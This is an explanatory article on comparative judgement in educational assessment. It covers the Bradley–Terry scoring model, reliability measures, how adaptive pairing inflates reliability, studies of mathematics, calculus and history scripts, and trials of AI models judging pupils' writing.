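Suppose judges compare three essays, A, B and C, 15 times per pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. The model's scores are the ones that make these results most likely, which are 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C. The gap between A and B is 0.69, and exp(0.69) is about 2, so the odds that A beats B are 2 to 1, or 10 wins out of 15. The gap between A and C is twice as large, so the odds are 4 to 1, or 12 wins out of 15. Real results rarely fit this neatly, but the calculation is the same.

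Adding 5 to all three scores would leave every probability unchanged, so the scale has no natural pass mark. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes how researchers get around this by mixing in scripts that already have grades.

Each score also has a standard error, which shrinks as the script takes part in more comparisons:

$$SE_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum p(1-p)}}.$$

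The sum runs over the script's comparisons, and p is the script's chance of winning each one. For essay A, the standard error is about 0.42. An even match adds 0.25 to the sum, while a match that one script has a 91% chance of winning adds only 0.08, so close pairs give more information.

Judges don't need to compare every pair. 1,000 scripts make 499,500 pairs, but a common guideline is ten comparisons per script, or 10,000 in total. Each comparison involves two scripts, so judges would read each script 20 times on average.

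### Two kinds of reliability

The measure that researchers report most often is scale separation reliability:

$$\text{SSR}=\frac{\text{observed variance of the scores}-\text{mean error variance}}{\text{observed variance of the scores}}.$$

A script's error variance is the square of its standard error. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the error variances average 0.6, the reliability is (4 − 0.6)/4 = 0.85. Under the model, 85% of the variation in scores then comes from differences that the judges see between scripts, and the rest from chance.

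A more direct test is to have two independent groups judge the same scripts and correlate their scores. Jones, Swan and Pollitt (2015), in *Assessing mathematical problem solving using comparative judgement*, did this with 18 GCSE mathematics scripts and about 150 comparisons per group. The scale separation reliability was 0.80 for one group and 0.93 for the other, and the two groups' scores correlated at 0.87. Some judges complained that their decisions felt arbitrary, since the scripts ran to as many as 47 pages. Yet the average scores correlated at 0.91 with the candidates' grades. The researchers had requested scripts with grades from A\* to D, and a wide range makes agreement easier.

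With only one group of judges, researchers can split it in half at random, correlate the two halves' scores, and repeat this many times. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated both measures for 101 sets of comparisons. The median was 0.91 for scale separation reliability and 0.79 for the split halves. Part of the gap arises because each half has only half of the comparisons. A standard formula estimates how reliability rises when we pool k equally good assessments that correlate at ρ:

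$$R_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

For two halves that correlate at 0.79, this gives 0.88, close to 0.91. But the two measures can differ widely. In one unpublished data set with nine novice judges, the scale separation reliability was 0.76 but the split halves correlated at only 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for a scale separation reliability of at least 0.8, instead of the usual 0.7.

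More comparisons don't help much if the judges want different things. When members of the public compared samples of cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza, scale separation reliability stayed below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per sample.

Pairs of similar quality are the most informative, so some systems use adaptive pairing, which chooses each new pair based on the results so far. This can make a scale look much more reliable than it is. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random.

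If all the scripts were equally good, every choice would be a coin toss. After the first round, the system would still pair winners with winners and losers with losers. A script that kept winning would seem to have beaten stronger and stronger opponents, and it would rarely meet the scripts at the bottom, which could show that its wins were luck. The scores would spread out, and the formula would count that spread as real differences in quality.

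The same thing happens with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive study of English essays, but 0.82 when judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays. A study without adaptive pairing had a reliability of only 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly better with the Principal Examiner's marks. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), one company has since made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, which runs the largest comparative judgement platform, has stopped investigating adaptive pairing.

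### A mathematics paper written without a mark scheme

GCSE mathematics papers consist mainly of short questions. Jones and Inglis (2015), in *The problem of assessing problem solving*, suggest that this is partly because markers have to agree on the answers. They criticise, for example, a question about a 2-by-2 square of dates on a calendar. The calculation it describes gives 7 wherever the square is placed. This pattern is worth explaining, but a candidate can earn full marks by doing the arithmetic without noticing it.

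Jones and Inglis commissioned four experienced question writers to produce an exam paper for comparative judgement and told them not to think about mark schemes. The writers produced an 11-page paper with six tasks and no marks beside the questions. Jones and Inglis then asked mathematics teachers to compare it with a typical GCSE paper, on a scale from −2 (a lot worse) to +2 (a lot better). The 94 teachers who gave complete answers rated it 0.83 for assessing problem solving and −1.10 for assessing mathematical content. They also expected their own pupils to do worse on it (−0.96), and many worried about how much reading it required.

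This fits the idea that mark schemes hold question writers back, but no similar group wrote a paper with a mark scheme under the same conditions for comparison. The writers also knew that the pupils would be near the start of their two-year course, which may explain the low rating for content.

The paper went to 750 pupils aged 14 or 15 at two schools, and Jones and Inglis had their work assessed in two ways:

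1. For comparative judgement, 15 judges made 3,607 choices between scripts, picking the pupil who seemed "most mathematically able". They ranged from first-year doctoral students to experienced teachers, and none of them saw a mark scheme. Five other judges made 1,250 choices between scripts from a random sample of 250 pupils.
2. For marking, an examination writer produced a 16-page scheme after the paper was finished, which often told markers to use their own judgement. Three teachers with at least ten years' experience marked all the scripts, and a fourth re-marked the sample (except for one script, skipped by accident).

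| Correlation | Comparative judgement | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two independent assessments of the sample | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| With predicted GCSE grades, all 750 pupils | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| With predicted GCSE grades, second assessment of the sample | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Scores from comparison correlated with marks from the scheme at 0.86 for all the pupils and 0.89 for the sample. Because of measurement error, two methods with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.91 should correlate at only about 0.88 (the square root of 0.86 × 0.91), even when they measure exactly the same thing. The two methods therefore put the pupils in almost the same order.

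This is good evidence that judges can do without a mark scheme, but not that they do better without one. The markers agreed slightly more closely than the judges, and their marks predicted grades about equally well. The markers had more experience, though, and Jones and Inglis describe the marking as unusually resource-intensive. They also concede that the exam paper still looked like a traditional mathematics paper, which may be why it could be marked reliably. A stronger case for comparative judgement would need to test it on work that markers can't mark reliably.

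The judges were paid on the basis of 50 comparisons an hour, which left 72 seconds to compare two 11-page scripts. At that speed, the main exercise would have taken about 72 hours, or nearly 6 minutes per pupil.

Jones and Inglis also asked the judges what had influenced them, and 13 of the 20 replied. Those who replied rated well-structured presentation and an attempt at every question about as highly as formal notation and mathematical vocabulary. One admitted to marking pupils down for rude comments and silly drawings.

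### Calculus scripts judged by people who knew no calculus

If judges are partly responding to presentation, people who can't follow the mathematics might produce a similar ranking. Jones and Alcock (2014), in *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, tested this in a calculus class where 194 first-year undergraduates judged one another's work. The students had 15 minutes to explain, on one page, the properties of an unusual function of two variables. Each student was then supposed to compare 20 pairs of classmates' answers online, choosing the answer in each pair that showed better conceptual understanding.

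Mathematics lecturers and postgraduates judged the same scripts, and so did nine social science postgraduates who had never taken a calculus course. The analysis covered 168 scripts, with 1,217 comparisons from each group. Jones and Alcock had randomly split the students and the experts into two groups each.

| Judges | Scale separation reliability | Correlation between the two groups | Correlation with experts' average scores |
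|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.93 and 0.89 | 0.86 | – |
| Students | 0.73 and 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Social scientists | 0.97 | – | 0.64 |

The social scientists, who understood the work least, had the highest scale separation reliability. The system used adaptive pairing, which may have inflated their figure most because their comparisons were all kept in one group. The social scientists also had a simple standard to apply. In interviews, they justified their choices entirely by presentation, while the experts also discussed the mathematics.

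Presentation was a surprisingly good guide. Jones and Alcock used the size of each scanned file as a rough measure of how much a student had written, and its rank correlation with the scores was 0.45 for both the experts and the social scientists. Students who understand more probably write more, so the experts may not have been rewarding length for its own sake. But students who knew that judges like these would decide their grades could gain by filling the page neatly.

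One student spotted another problem. At least half of the scripts that this student read called the function continuous everywhere. It isn't, since near the point (1, 0) its value is close to 1 on one side and −1 on the other. The people who had made this mistake were also acting as judges, and would presumably prefer answers that repeated it. (The system also showed some students their own script 29 times by accident, and they preferred it every time.)

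Jones and Alcock argue that the students judged well because they had no criteria. The experiment can't show this, because no group judged with criteria. The students had also received a checklist before the test, which included whether all their statements were correct and their explanations convincing. They may have remembered it when judging.

### Marking, ranking and comparing history answers

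*Rank ordering versus marking* (Holmes, Black and Morin, 2017), a study for Ofqual, the examinations regulator in England, compared three ways of assessing exam answers. It used one question from each of three AS-level history papers and 60 answers to each question. Six to eight examiners had marked the answers with the mark scheme in an earlier study. For each question, a group of 12 to 15 examiners, most of them new to the paper, then arranged all 60 answers in order of quality and also made 60 comparisons each between pairs of answers.

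The examiners did not use the mark scheme, but they still had guidance. The Principal Examiners had drawn diagrams of what makes a good answer, and every examiner attended a day of training. For the ranking, the examiners also had six or seven sample answers to illustrate the scale. The study therefore doesn't test comparison without criteria.

| Measure, averaged over the three questions | Marking | Ranking | Paired comparison |
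|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two examiners | 0.53 | 0.52 | – |
| Correlation between an examiner and the Principal Examiner | 0.57 | 0.59 | – |
| Scale separation reliability | – | – | 0.88 |
| Correlation of pooled results with marks on the candidates' other paper | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The 0.88 for paired comparison is the reliability of a scale that pools the choices of a whole group, while the 0.53 for marking is the agreement between two individual markers. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that paired comparison is far more reliable. By the formula for pooling, the average mark from seven markers who correlate at 0.53 would have a reliability of 0.89. The pooled results of all three methods, compared in the last row, hardly differ.

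Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested this explanation on GCSE English essays that 17 people had marked. They took the pairs from a real comparative judgement study and simulated each decision by picking the essay that one of the markers had given the higher mark. The resulting scores predicted pupils' results on other tests at least as well as scores from the real comparisons did. Any advantage of comparative judgement over ordinary marking therefore seems to come from the number of judgements and the statistical model, rather than from comparing essays directly.

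Pooling helps only if the markers agree to some extent. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the average correlation between markers of the physics essays was 0.054. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 70 such markers.

Paired comparison can also take a long time. In the Ofqual study, examiners spent about 15 minutes per answer on ranking, and Holmes and colleagues assume that marking takes slightly less. Each paired comparison took 5 minutes on average, so the 705 comparisons for one question took about 60 hours.

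To make the test fairer, the researchers repeatedly drew smaller random samples from these 705 comparisons. Fewer than a fifth of the comparisons were enough to predict candidates' marks on the other paper as well as a single marker could. Making that many comparisons would take about 10½ minutes per answer. Matching the accuracy of two markers would take 12½ minutes per answer, while the two markers themselves would need up to 30.

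The saving may be smaller in practice, because the model was close to failing with so few comparisons and an examination board would want a safety margin. In Benton and Gallacher's study, paired comparison predicted other results about as well as double marking but took longer, at 23½ minutes per essay compared with 14.

### A high score is not a correct answer

Mathematics questions often have right answers, but a comparative scale doesn't show which pupils found them. In No More Marking's *Using comparative judgement to assess mathematical reasoning*, 142 teachers made 16,840 comparisons between the work of 1,776 pupils. One question was how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 24. There are ten: 888, the six arrangements of 9, 8 and 7, and the three arrangements of 9, 9 and 6.

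The company published sample scripts from different points on the scale and described one strong script as not quite correct because it used 9 + 9 + 6. A reader pointed out that the question allows repeated digits. A pupil who wrongly ruled them out would find only six of the ten numbers. Judges could still prefer a clear, systematic account of those six to a muddled account of all ten, and nobody could tell from the scores that anything was wrong.

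This limits what comparative judgement can do for unsolved questions. It could rank proposed proofs by how convincing mathematicians find them, but the top-ranked proof might still be invalid. The *Editorial* (2022) of the journal *Research Matters* suggests that the method suits work whose quality matters more than its correctness. It also reports that some judges, against instructions, mark both scripts in the usual way because they can't compare them otherwise.

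### AI models as judges

No More Marking first tried having AI models mark pupils' writing against written criteria. According to the company's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, the models sometimes made large and baffling errors even when the overall figures looked good. The company found that the models did much better when they chose between two pieces of writing.

Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could ‘revolutionise’ assessment* reports a 2025 trial with 5,251 pupils in Year 7 (aged 11 or 12) at 44 schools. The AI model's choices matched 81% of the 3,640 made by teachers. In the company's previous Year 7 assessment, teachers had agreed with one another 87% of the time. The model made every choice twice, because AI models tend to favour a piece for its position in the pair.

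A later, much larger assessment covered about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 schools. Most schools let the AI make 90% of the comparisons. No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that the AI agreed with teachers on 83% of 133,983 choices. Half of the disagreements were over pieces no more than 15 points apart, on a scale from about 300 to 700. Only 324 disagreements were over pieces more than 80 points apart.

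Agreement of 83% doesn't mean that the AI was wrong 17% of the time, because human judges also disagree with each other. If each judge has a 91% chance of preferring one piece to another, two judges who choose independently will agree about that pair 84% of the time. For evenly matched pieces, they will agree half the time. The best benchmark is how often a second teacher agrees with the first on the same pairs, and the company's evidence on this is mixed. The company calls 83% similar to the usual agreement between teachers, but Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* gives 80–85% for AI and 85–90% for teachers.

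Agreement on random pairs is also a fairly easy test. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.64 between the social scientists' and experts' rankings means they would have put about 72% of random calculus pairs in the same order. The AI models did better, with agreement percentages in the low 80s, though on different material and against individual teachers' choices. They could still have reached that level while judging partly by length or fluency.

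Most disagreements were small, but this is only partly reassuring because the AI made most of the choices used to build the scale. If the AI overrated a certain kind of writing, the scale would too, and a teacher who disagreed could appear to be wrong. No More Marking examined the largest disagreements and attributed all of them to teachers misreading poor handwriting or, in the earlier trial, sometimes clicking the wrong button. That may be right, but the company sells the service. It would be more convincing if an independent group of teachers judged the same pairs without knowing the AI's choices.

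The trial also provides some evidence that doesn't depend on agreement over individual pairs. For 2,297 pupils, scores from the trial correlated at 0.65 with scores from a similar assessment the previous September, compared with 0.58 between two earlier assessments with human judges. The AI was evidently measuring something stable that teachers also reward, but the two correlations come from different pairs of assessments, so they don't show that it measures writing better than teachers do.

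Schools can save a lot of time this way. At a school with 269 Year 7 pupils, the head of department spent 72 minutes on the whole assessment.

Anyone who uses several AI models as judges instead of one has to decide how much to trust each. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, found that AI judges' preferences are often inconsistent, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with a number for each judge that measures how sharply the judge separates better work from worse. The extended model estimates these numbers from the comparisons, without human labels, and it produced better rankings than simple averaging. The judges it rated highly also tended to contradict themselves least. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, as the social scientists showed. If most of the judges preferred longer answers, this method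 might give less weight to one that didn't.

Marking decisions in England's public examinations must involve human judgement, according to Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026). These examinations also still use official mark schemes. According to No More Marking's *Solving GCSE mocks*, schools that use comparative judgement for other work still want teachers and pupils to use the official schemes for practice examinations.
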